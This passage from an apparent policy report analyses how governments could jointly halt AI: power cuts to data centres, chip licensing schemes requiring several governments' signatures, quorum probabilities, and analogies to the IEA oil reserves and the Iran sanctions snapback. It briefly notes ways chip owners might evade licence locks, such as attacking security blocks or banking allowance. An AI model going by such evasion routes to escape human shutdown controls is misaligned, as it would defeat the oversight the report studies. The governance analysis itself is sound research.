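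If one of these states refused, the others could not use their own grids to cut power to its data centres, but they could still disconnect their own without its consent. A state that cuts the power alone mainly harms itself and the foreign customers of its data centres, so other governments have less reason to fear this than a cut-off of chips.

### Five countries and one order

Suppose five countries, each with a fifth of the world's AI computing power, receive the same order to cut electricity to their data centres. Each government first needs time to obtain legal authority. No operator cooperates, so after the power is cut, each site keeps running on stored fuel while the government stops new deliveries. The figures are invented.

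| Country | Legal delay (hours) | Backup fuel (hours) | Time to stop (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| D | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| E | 240 | 72 | 312 |

If *L* is a country's legal delay and *F* its fuel reserve, the time to a full stop is the largest of the five sums:

T = max(*L*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ) = 240 + 72 = 312 hours

The shutdown takes 13 days to complete. The AI data centres in A, B, C and D have all stopped after four days, but those in E run for another nine, during which they are the only ones running in the world. Reducing the fuel reserves in A, B, C or D would not shorten the shutdown.

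If E passed a law in advance that cut its legal delay from 240 hours to 24, it would finish at the same time as D, and the full stop would take four days. If officials in every country could also enter the sites and stop the generators, only the legal delays would determine how long the stop took. D would then be the slowest, at three days.

Countries that can act quickly may still prefer to wait. If B acted at once, it would be without AI for more than 12 days while E carried on. The parties could agree to cut the power together once E was ready, which would be fairer but would leave most of the world's AI running for ten days. A common date makes more sense for a halt meant to restrain competition, but if a particular system was already doing damage, each country should stop it as soon as it could.

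### Hospitals, payments and everyone else

Many data centres run AI alongside ordinary computing. In the paper's example, the dangerous agent shares a building with other tenants, who would all lose their servers if the power cut worked. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre took more than 600 public systems offline, including postal banking, and some stayed down for weeks. A month later, a software fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia interrupted payment apps and several British banks for much of a day. AI systems already support many American services, according to ARI (2026). A campus built only for AI training has fewer outside users, so cutting its power would do less harm.

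If officials couldn't find the right data centre, they might consider blacking out a whole region. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. At that average of about $143 per person per day, a two-day blackout affecting three million people would cost about $860 million.

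The deaths from a regional blackout might matter more than the financial losses. When Texas ran short of electricity during a winter storm in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A regional blackout would also be a poor way to stop AI, because homes and small shops would lose power first, while hospitals and data centres switched to their generators.

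Disconnecting many data centres at once could also endanger the grid, because power stations would suddenly be producing too much electricity. After the first two events in Virginia, a PJM executive worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand disappeared. In July 2026, more than 3,000 megawatts did, and the grid's frequency shifted noticeably but the grid kept running. Grid operators could probably manage a larger planned cut if they had time to reduce generation in stages.

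An order to the data centre operator would avoid most of this damage. The operator can stop one customer's machines while keeping the hospital records in the next room online. It can also warn users and save evidence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would let officials require developers to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model. A power cut allows none of this. It also doesn't delete the model, so someone would have to guard the site or remove the hardware before the electricity came back.

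Governments planning a joint shutdown should therefore first order operators to carry it out, then send police and engineers to any site whose operator refuses. It is also worth preparing to cut the grid connection to sites that have little backup power, and to those where police could stop the generators at the same time.

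## Chips that would need several governments' consent to run

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would run only while they had a valid licence from a group of governments, and would slow down or stop once the licence ran out. Governments could then halt all such chips, wherever they were, by not signing the next licence, whereas a power cut works only where someone orders it and someone else carries it out. No chip on sale works this way, but the proposal would let its designers choose exactly how many governments must agree to a shutdown, which none of the arrangements described so far allows.

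### How the licence would work

The general method is called offline licensing because a chip can check a licence without being online. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, likens the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing work. The most detailed hardware design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It works in five steps:

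1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero, so it can't do any useful work.
2. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number. The chip's owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The security block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block increases the allowance.
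5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block shuts off the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. One block would be easy to bypass, so Petrie puts thousands on each chip, each controlling a different essential function. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100.

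A licence requirement would be harder for a chip's owner to evade than a signal to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. The owner could block the signal and keep the chip running, but blocking a licence would only make the chip stop sooner.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't immediately shut down a data centre. If each licence allowed three days of continuous work and the chips renewed at different times, half of the busy chips would stop within a day and a half of the last signature, and the rest by the end of the third day. Shorter licences would stop the chips faster but cause more accidental outages. Because the allowance counts operations, not days, an owner who expected a halt could leave some chips idle and use their remaining allowance later.

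*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system called FlexHEG. It seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The guarantee processor can enforce detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for training runs above a certain size. Governments could then halt large training runs without stopping a hospital's software. The design would be open source so that every government could inspect it.

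A FlexHEG licence could require signatures from one, a majority or all of a set of governments. The same governments would have to control software updates, because anyone able to replace the software could remove the licence check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would therefore allow an update only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it. A version that relied on Nvidia's existing firmware (the software built into its chips) would probably leave control of updates with Nvidia, which the American government could order to change the software.

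Unlike cutting the power, licensing does not require officials to find the building where a dangerous system is running. It could also help states check on one another. If a government could prove that nobody had issued a licence for its chips, other governments would know the chips were off without inspecting the site. Petrie and colleagues think such a proof is possible but harder than proving that a licence exists.

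To limit the governments' power over chip owners, Petrie and colleagues suggest that some work could continue without a licence, such as work on small clusters or with particular models that the authorities have approved as safe. Exempting small clusters would be useful in a halt on training, but a dangerous model that had already finished training might escape the shutdown by running on them. Permanently approving a model is also risky, because its dangers may only become clear later.

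### What engineers can build today

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware. The scale runs from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Several of the ratings are relevant to licensing.

| What the proposal needs | Ansari's rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote checks that use security features already on sale | Near-term | Protection against an owner who physically attacks the chip |
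| Off-switches built into the hardware | Requires R&D | A working prototype |
| FlexHEG enclosures | Requires R&D | Strong physical security, which could take several years |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | A prototype, and a way to manage the keys |
| Remote shut-off of chips in other countries | Requires R&D; politically speculative | A detailed plan for sharing the authority |

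Intel has already sold processors with locked features that customers pay to unlock later. Ansari compares this with a proposal from RAND under which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance. The H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine and prove to an outsider what it is running. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), was meant to add licensing within a year, ideally by updating the firmware of chips already sold.

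The H100's security features exist to protect cloud customers' data, and an owner with a laboratory could attack the chip directly. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks, which have about 40,000 transistors each, are large enough to include defences against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

Ansari argues that the lock doesn't have to be perfect. A state could break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would be slow and expensive, and inspectors might notice. Nuclear inspectors accept a similar standard, in which tampering is possible but leaves evidence. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

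Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began at the start of 2027, licensing would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Chips without the feature would remain outside the system, and about half of today's chips could still be working in seven years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a census based on chipmakers' records, after which owners would return some chips for refitting. The paper says coverage should be good because a few large companies own most of the chips, but that nobody could rule out a secret government data centre. The proposal would probably exempt gaming GPUs.

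A country with its own fabs could also leave the agreement by making chips without the lock. Petrie and colleagues calculate that governments would have reason to stay under three conditions: a government that broke the agreement would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the AI race, because the others would notice in time; an uncontrolled race would carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe; and winning would be worth less than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power. If losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero, a rough calculation shows that leaving is worth about the same as staying at those limits (0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01). A government that was more confident of winning, or less afraid of a catastrophe, would leave.

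### How many governments should have to agree

Suppose that five governments share control of the chips and judge each warning independently. When a shutdown is warranted, each consents to it with probability 0.9. In a false alarm, each consents with probability 0.05. These probabilities are invented, but they show what each quorum would do. If stopping requires at least *k* of *n* governments and each consents with probability *p*, the chance of a shutdown is:

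P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* governments out of *n*. For three of five in a real emergency, this gives:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 ≈ 99%

In the last two columns of the table, the governments don't always judge independently. Half of the time, all five follow a single shared judgement, which is right as often as one government's would be.

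| Governments needed to stop | Real emergency | False alarm | Real emergency, judgement shared half the time | False alarm, judgement shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% | 95% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% | 95% | 3.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.1% | 95% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.003% | 91% | 2.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% | 75% | 2.5% |

If five governments judge independently and all must agree to stop the chips, the chips almost never stop by mistake, but they keep running in 41 per cent of real emergencies. If any one government can stop them, they stop in nearly every real emergency and in 23 per cent of false alarms. Ten false alarms in a year would then carry a 92 per cent chance of at least one mistaken shutdown. If three of the five had to agree, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

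The single-government rule is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for the group. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate then decides for everyone, so the group acts too often.

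More participants make this worse. If ten governments could each stop the chips alone, 40 per cent of false alarms would lead to a shutdown, and with twenty it would be 64 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be reluctant to act on their own judgement alone and could, for example, discuss the decision first or defer to the group. A quorum would enforce something similar without relying on anyone's restraint.

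Shared judgement considerably weakens the case for the three-of-five rule. The rule now misses about 5 per cent of real emergencies instead of 1 per cent, and false alarms cause about 22 times as many shutdowns. If the governments always followed the same judgement, every rule would lead to a shutdown in 90 per cent of real emergencies and 5 per cent of false alarms, and five governments would be no better than one. Shared judgement makes unanimity easier to reach in a real emergency, but it also makes the governments more likely to agree on a mistake.

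The governments would almost inevitably share some sources. They would probably read the same incident report from the same developer and consult some of the same experts. They could reduce this overlap by giving each government's own evaluators access to the evidence. Alliances are harder to deal with. If the five governments included the United States and two allies that always followed it, a rule requiring consent from three would give the United States sole control, and China would probably refuse to join.

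### Consent to continue

Under a licence system, governments consent to keep the chips running rather than vote to shut them down. If the chips need signatures from *k* of *n* governments to run, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop them. With five governments, any one can stop the chips if all five must sign, and any two can if four must sign. If one signature is enough, all five must refuse. The unilateralist's curse then applies to running the chips, because the government least worried about the danger can keep them on for everyone. In the example, this would happen in 41 per cent of real emergencies.

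If chips need signatures from three of five governments to run, three refusals stop them, just as three votes would in an ordinary vote to stop. The difference is that a government that cannot decide counts towards a shutdown under licensing, but against one in a vote. Suppose that in a real emergency 90 per cent of governments want to stop, 5 per cent want to continue and 5 per cent cannot decide in time, and that in a false alarm the shares are 5, 85 and 10 per cent. A vote would stop the chips in 99 per cent of real emergencies and 0.1 per cent of false alarms. Licensing would stop them in 99.9 per cent of real emergencies, but also in 2.7 per cent of false alarms.

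Missed signatures could also stop the chips when there was no alarm. If licences needed daily renewal by five governments, each might fail to sign once in every thousand renewals. At that rate, requiring all five signatures would give an 84 per cent chance of at least one accidental shutdown a year. Requiring only three would reduce the chance to about four in a million, provided the failures were independent. Under either rule, a successful attack on the shared licensing system could stop all the chips.

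Licensing would do the most to weaken countries that refused to join a shutdown. If every chip needed signatures from three governments to run, such a country would have to persuade two others to sign. Without those signatures, its chips would stop even if it kept the electricity on and guarded the buildings, unless its engineers could disable the licensing check.

However, a minority could use the same power to coerce the others. If the chips needed four signatures to run, two governments could refuse to renew the licences until the rest lifted sanctions or made a trade concession. Each renewal would give them another chance, and the others would have only days to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran created a similar legal opportunity for coercion, because UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

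Lowering the requirement to three signatures would protect the majority from blackmail by two governments, but the majority could still coerce the minority. If each licence applied to particular chips, three governments could keep signing for their own chips and refuse to sign for those of the other two. The governments could prevent this by agreeing that every licence must cover all registered chips, so that none of them could stop a rival's chips without stopping its own. But they could not then use licences to shut down a single rogue data centre.

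### China, Nvidia and the location bills

China has already objected to the possibility that American chips could be shut down remotely. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume H20 sales. The regulator mentioned calls in Congress for tracking technology in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

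Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of remote access. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post against adding a built-in kill switch, which he said would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund defending the American location bill, quotes his slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

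Although Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, the security argument is sound but limited. Petrie lists a similar danger, that anyone who destroyed all the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. The suggested remedy is to keep encrypted backups in several places. Sharing control of the keys would similarly protect against theft, since a thief would need to obtain several.

The Chinese complaint was about a hidden switch under American control, so it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an open design if it held one of the keys. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any arrangement that concentrates the power to disable them in a few chip-producing states. In August 2025, Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.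 They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so security may not have been their main reason. Even so, if fear of a foreign switch leads buyers to Huawei, a lock that only American companies install will be on fewer chips.

American lawmakers have moved away from shutting chips down. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former chip designer, told Reuters that he planned a bill to require tracking of exported chips and prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which eight House members introduced that May, focused on the chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the bill, pointed out that it would also have officials assess further mechanisms, including a kill switch.

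The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. This version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic inspections of the customer's site could be enough under the committee's text, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman objects that a smuggler who knows the inspection date can prepare for it. The committee also extended the deadline for the first security requirements from 180 days to a year after the bill becomes law. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

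The clause on kill switches quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Fund states that the bill forbids kill switches, but under this clause Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach it, along with the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed in early December 2026.

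Nvidia has become more willing to track chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

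On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a site has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. The article does not mention a way to switch the chips off.

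Rehman notes that the committee's text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. If the department kept those records, negotiators of a later halt would have part of the census they need for chips that have no lock.

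## The oil emergency system, a joint response agreed in advance

Joint control of chips is still a proposal, but governments have run a joint emergency system for oil for half a century. The International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris coordinates the emergency reserves of 32 countries, which have released oil together six times. Under its founding treaty, the agency's staff can trigger compulsory measures that go ahead unless a large majority of members votes to cancel them. Members have never used this procedure, including for the six releases.

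### What the treaty requires

Industrial countries set up the agency after Arab oil producers imposed an embargo over American support for Israel in the 1973 war. Sixteen governments signed its treaty in November 1974. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as published on Latvia's official law website, Likumi.lv, includes amendments up to 2022. Each member must hold enough oil to maintain its normal consumption for 90 days without net imports (imports minus exports), up from 60 days originally. A country that exports more oil than it imports doesn't have to hold any.

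The main trigger is a loss of supplies equal to 7 per cent of the group's consumption. Every member must then cut its consumption by 7 per cent, and the group shares out the remaining oil. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the cut rises to 10 per cent. If only one country loses more than 7 per cent, it bears the first 7 per cent and the others make up the rest.

A formula fixes each country's share in advance:

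Supply right = permitted consumption − (own reserve duty ÷ group's reserve duty) × group's shortfall

Suppose a country normally uses 2 million barrels a day and is responsible for a tenth of the group's required reserves. After the 7 per cent cut, it may use 1.86 million. If the group is still short by 1 million barrels a day, the country must draw 0.1 million from its reserves, so it is entitled to 1.76 million from production and imports. If it is still getting 1.9 million from those sources, it must pass 0.14 million on to other members.

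The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, decides whether there is a shortfall. It uses figures on stocks, consumption and transport that governments must collect from oil companies, and must consult the companies before deciding. Once it reports a shortfall, a committee of senior officials has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to report. The Governing Board, which consists of ministers or their delegates, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. Unless the Board votes to cancel or change the measures, members must carry them out within 15 days. The whole procedure takes 23 days at most.

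### Who could cancel the measures

Each country has three general votes, plus votes based on how much oil it consumes. The treaty's table covers 30 countries with 190 combined votes, including 45 for the United States, 17 for Japan, 10 for Germany and 3 for Estonia. It leaves out Norway, which takes part under a separate agreement, and Latvia, a recent member. To cancel the measures for a group-wide shortfall, governments need 114 of the 190 combined votes and 68 of the 90 general votes.

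Suppose the Secretariat finds an 8 per cent shortfall shortly before an American election, and the US government wants to avoid cutting fuel consumption.

| Countries voting to cancel | Combined votes (114 needed) | General votes (68 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 45 | 3 | Measures go ahead |
| All G7 countries | 104 | 21 | Measures go ahead |
| All except eight of the smallest consumers | 166 | 66 | Measures go ahead |
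| All except the US, Japan, Germany and Spain | 113 | 78 | Measures go ahead |
| All except the US | 145 | 87 | Cancelled |

At least 23 of the 30 countries must agree to cancel the measures, so the United States can't cancel them alone. It also can't keep them in force if every other country wants to cancel, but any eight countries together can, however little oil they use. Cancelling help for a single country takes 27 countries.

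For emergency measures that the treaty doesn't provide for, the Board needs unanimity, not counting countries that abstain.

### Why voluntary releases took over

The treaty faced its first serious test in late 1978, when a revolution stopped most of Iran's oil exports. Other producers made up part of the loss, and the group's shortfall stayed below 7 per cent. But companies rushed to stockpile oil, and its price more than doubled within about a year. Sweden asked for help under the single-country rule, but the agency did not activate the rule. Instead, members promised in March 1979 to cut demand by about 5 per cent, which had little effect on the market.

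The trigger was based on lost supply, but most of the harm in 1979 came from higher prices. Sharing would also have meant telling companies to redirect cargoes between countries, which became less practical in the 1980s as companies traded more oil on open markets. Oil released onto an open market lowers the price for every buyer, so nobody has to decide which country receives it. In 1984 the Governing Board agreed that members could release stocks together well before a shortage reached the 7 per cent trigger.

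The new approach was more flexible, but it gave up the treaty's strongest feature, which is that the measures go ahead even if governments can't agree. A voluntary release happens only if they agree.

| Shock | Decision | Days from shock to decision | What members agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian revolution, 1978–79 | No activation | – | A promise to cut demand |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 17 January 1991 | 168 | 2.5 million barrels a day, mostly from stocks |
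| Hurricane Katrina, 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 | 60 million barrels |
| Libyan uprising, mid-February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 126 | 60 million barrels |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | 1 March and 1 April 2022 | 5 and 36 | 182.7 million barrels in two releases |
| Iran war, 28 February 2026 | 11 March 2026 | 11 | 400 million barrels |

The decisions in 1990 and 2011 were slow because members waited to see whether Saudi Arabia and other producers would replace the lost oil. Members had much less to argue about when a hurricane had visibly shut down American refineries. In 1991 they acted on the day the American-led air campaign began, under a plan they had approved six days earlier. The oil price fell steeply that day, but the release can't explain the whole drop, because traders were also reacting to news from the war.

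### Hormuz, 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 almost closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries nearly 20 million barrels of oil a day. The Nation (Thailand)'s *IEA approves record 400 million-barrel oil release after Iran war disrupts supply* (2026) reports that the IEA's decision to release 400 million barrels was unanimous and that it set no timetable. This equaled about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. Oil from members in Asia and Oceania was available at once, and the rest began to follow at the end of March, according to the IEA (2026).

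This release was again voluntary. The Baltic States' Energy Ministers (2026) called it a "voluntary collective action", and the Secretariat does not appear to have formally found a shortfall, though it probably could have. Members use roughly 45 million barrels a day, so the 7 per cent trigger is a little over 3 million. Japan and South Korea alone normally receive about that much through the strait.

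The pledges that the IEA (2026) listed in March totaled 426 million barrels, including 172.2 million from the United States and 79.8 million from Japan. Most countries pledged roughly in proportion to their oil consumption, but Japan, which depends heavily on the strait, offered more than twice its share. Canada and Mexico promised extra production instead of stocks. Switzerland and the Slovak Republic were not on the list, and Belgium pledged 0.3 million barrels, the same as Estonia. The list was provisional, and there is no record of a penalty for Switzerland, the Slovak Republic or Belgium.

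Late delivery was a bigger problem than small pledges. Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026) reported that the US energy secretary said in March the American oil would take about 120 days to deliver, which would have meant mid-July. By early October the United States had marketed only about 130 million barrels, according to The National's *Opening the taps on diesel reserves is a risky gamble for Europe* (2026), and the group as a whole still owed about 100 million.

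By then the worst shortage was of diesel. The American reserve is almost entirely crude oil, while Europe holds large stocks of diesel. President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other governments released more, and on 2 October the G7 agreed to release up to 100 million barrels over four months. But most of that oil had already been promised in March. Euronews' *G7’s 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) describes a document in which the 100 million barrels are the unfinished part of the March release. JPMorgan analysts reached the same conclusion, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026).

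The agency could do little more than ask members to release the oil they had pledged. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, wrote to those that had not yet released all of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*. On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to speed up the remaining releases, again without a timetable, Schuler's *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (2026) reported. By then, some members had released more than they had promised.

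Members had released 349 million barrels by mid-November, with 71 million more due by the end of February 2027, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*. About 37 million of the remaining barrels were American, so the United States, which had threatened the other members, was the furthest behind. If the schedule holds, members will exceed the 400 million barrels they promised, nearly a year after the decision. Governments planned to release oil faster after the American elections on 3 November, although the data company Kpler had expected them to lose interest, according to Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟*.

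Even a government that keeps its promise may not deliver the oil. In much of Europe, the law requires companies to hold the emergency stocks. A government "releases" these stocks by lowering the requirement, but a company may then keep the fuel. The National points out that commercial fuel stocks around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp rose in September despite the shortage. An AI agreement that only permitted or encouraged companies to stop would have the same weakness.

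### Why members believe each other

The promises are credible mainly because the oil is already in storage. A government can't build up 90 days' worth of oil during a crisis, and the others can check beforehand whether it has that much. The demand cuts promised in 1979 had nothing comparable behind them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for every party to build a way to shut down each of its large data centres and show the others in advance that it works.

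But the agency can't force a country to keep its stocks up. Australia fell below 90 days in 2012 and stayed below for more than a decade. The agency published the figures, which was embarrassing for Australia, but the country kept its vote and its place on the Board. Australia still pledged 4.8 million barrels in 2026.

With these figures, members also don't have to rely on one another's word during a crisis. The figures come from governments and companies, so they are not fully independent, but the Secretariat has collected them every month for decades, and a false report would have to be consistent with years of earlier ones. An AI agency would need a similar record of chips and data centres before an emergency, since a government could easily dispute a count that began on the day the emergency did.

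Every few years, members' officials also practise responding to an imaginary disruption, and teams from other countries review each member's emergency plans. This probably helps explain why governments could send in national plans within days of the decision in March 2026. Rehearsing an AI shutdown would be more disruptive, because a convincing test would mean switching off machines that people were using.

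Sharing the burden by oil consumption gives the members a starting point, so they don't have to bargain over every barrel. The treaty's own formula would no longer work well for this. The United States now exports more oil than it imports, so it has no reserve duty and the formula would not require it to draw down any stocks. The same governments also expect to need each other in the next crisis, which gives a member some reason to deliver late rather than not at all.

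### How far the comparison holds

The six oil releases are weak evidence that governments would make a joint sacrifice, because a government that releases oil benefits at once. It lowers fuel prices for its own voters and earns money from the sale, though it also runs down its reserves, and by October 2026 the American reserve was at its lowest level since 1982. Stopping AI would mean giving up income and perhaps a lead over a rival. The treaty's compulsory measures are closer to an AI shutdown, because they require every member to use less oil and some to hand oil to others. Members have not activated those measures in 50 years, even in 2026, when the loss of supply was probably large enough to trigger them.

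The members are also mostly allies. Full membership is open only to countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mainly rich democracies. China, the world's largest importer of crude oil, is only an associate, as is India, which has asked for full membership, according to the IEA. Both benefit when members release reserves and lower the world price, but have no obligations in return.

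The oil system can tolerate this because a barrel released in Japan eases the shortage whether or not China releases one. The treaty also allows members to keep exporting to outsiders during an emergency. France didn't join until 1992, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, but it took part in the 1991 release. But if China stayed out of an AI shutdown, its systems would keep running, and the countries that had stopped would have a strong reason to start again.

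It is also easier to establish that oil is short than that an AI system is dangerous. The Secretariat can compare the shortfall with a fixed percentage, and governments can check the calculation. An AI agency could measure the size of a training run in much the same way, but it would often have to use judgement to decide whether a system had escaped control. Governments would be less willing to let such a judgement take effect automatically.

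The voting weights would not transfer easily either. Suppose 30 countries adopted the same rules for AI but divided the 100 consumption votes in proportion to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of that power is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which would give the United States 75 of the 190 votes and China 13. Blocking a decision takes 77 votes, so the United States could do it with any one ally, while China would need several large partners or at least seven small ones.

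## The Iran sanctions snapback, which one party could trigger

The oil treaty's compulsory measures begin when the agency's staff report a shortage. In 2015, UN Security Council Resolution 2231 gave a comparable power to each state in the nuclear deal with Iran. Any one of them could start a process that restored UN sanctions, and even a large majority of the Council might be unable to stop it. In 2020, the United States tried to use this "snapback", but almost every other government ignored it. In 2025, three European states succeeded, but Russia and China still refuse to recognise the sanctions.

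### How the veto was reversed

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, including those the UN Security Council had imposed in six resolutions since 2006. Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal. But a new resolution would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), so Russia or China could have blocked it to protect Iran.

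The drafters' solution was to have the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. The resolution's text, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out four steps:

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
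3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

The United States, for example, could notify the Council and then bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, even though a veto normally prevents action. Any seven members could also defeat the resolution by withholding their votes. Opinio Juris' *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2020), a lawyer's commentary, explains that the reason the resolution failed would not matter.

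The notifying state could stop the process by reporting within the 30 days that the problem was resolved. If nobody used the snapback, it would expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025. The resolution did not specify who would decide whether a notification was valid.

### The American attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Two years later, it tried to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. When the Security Council voted on 14 August 2020, only the Dominican Republic sided with the United States. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained. Six days later, the United States notified the Council under Resolution 2231. In her letter, the US ambassador, Craft (2020), described the United States as one of the participants named in the resolution.

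The resolution lists the United States by name. American lawyers argued in a paper circulated by the United Nations (2020) that this gave the country a fixed right, which it could not lose by leaving a non-binding political deal. Four elected members of the Council replied that only a participant state could notify. Russia added that the United States had said more than once that it was no longer a participant. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which shared many American worries about Iran, said the notification was not "effective", according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

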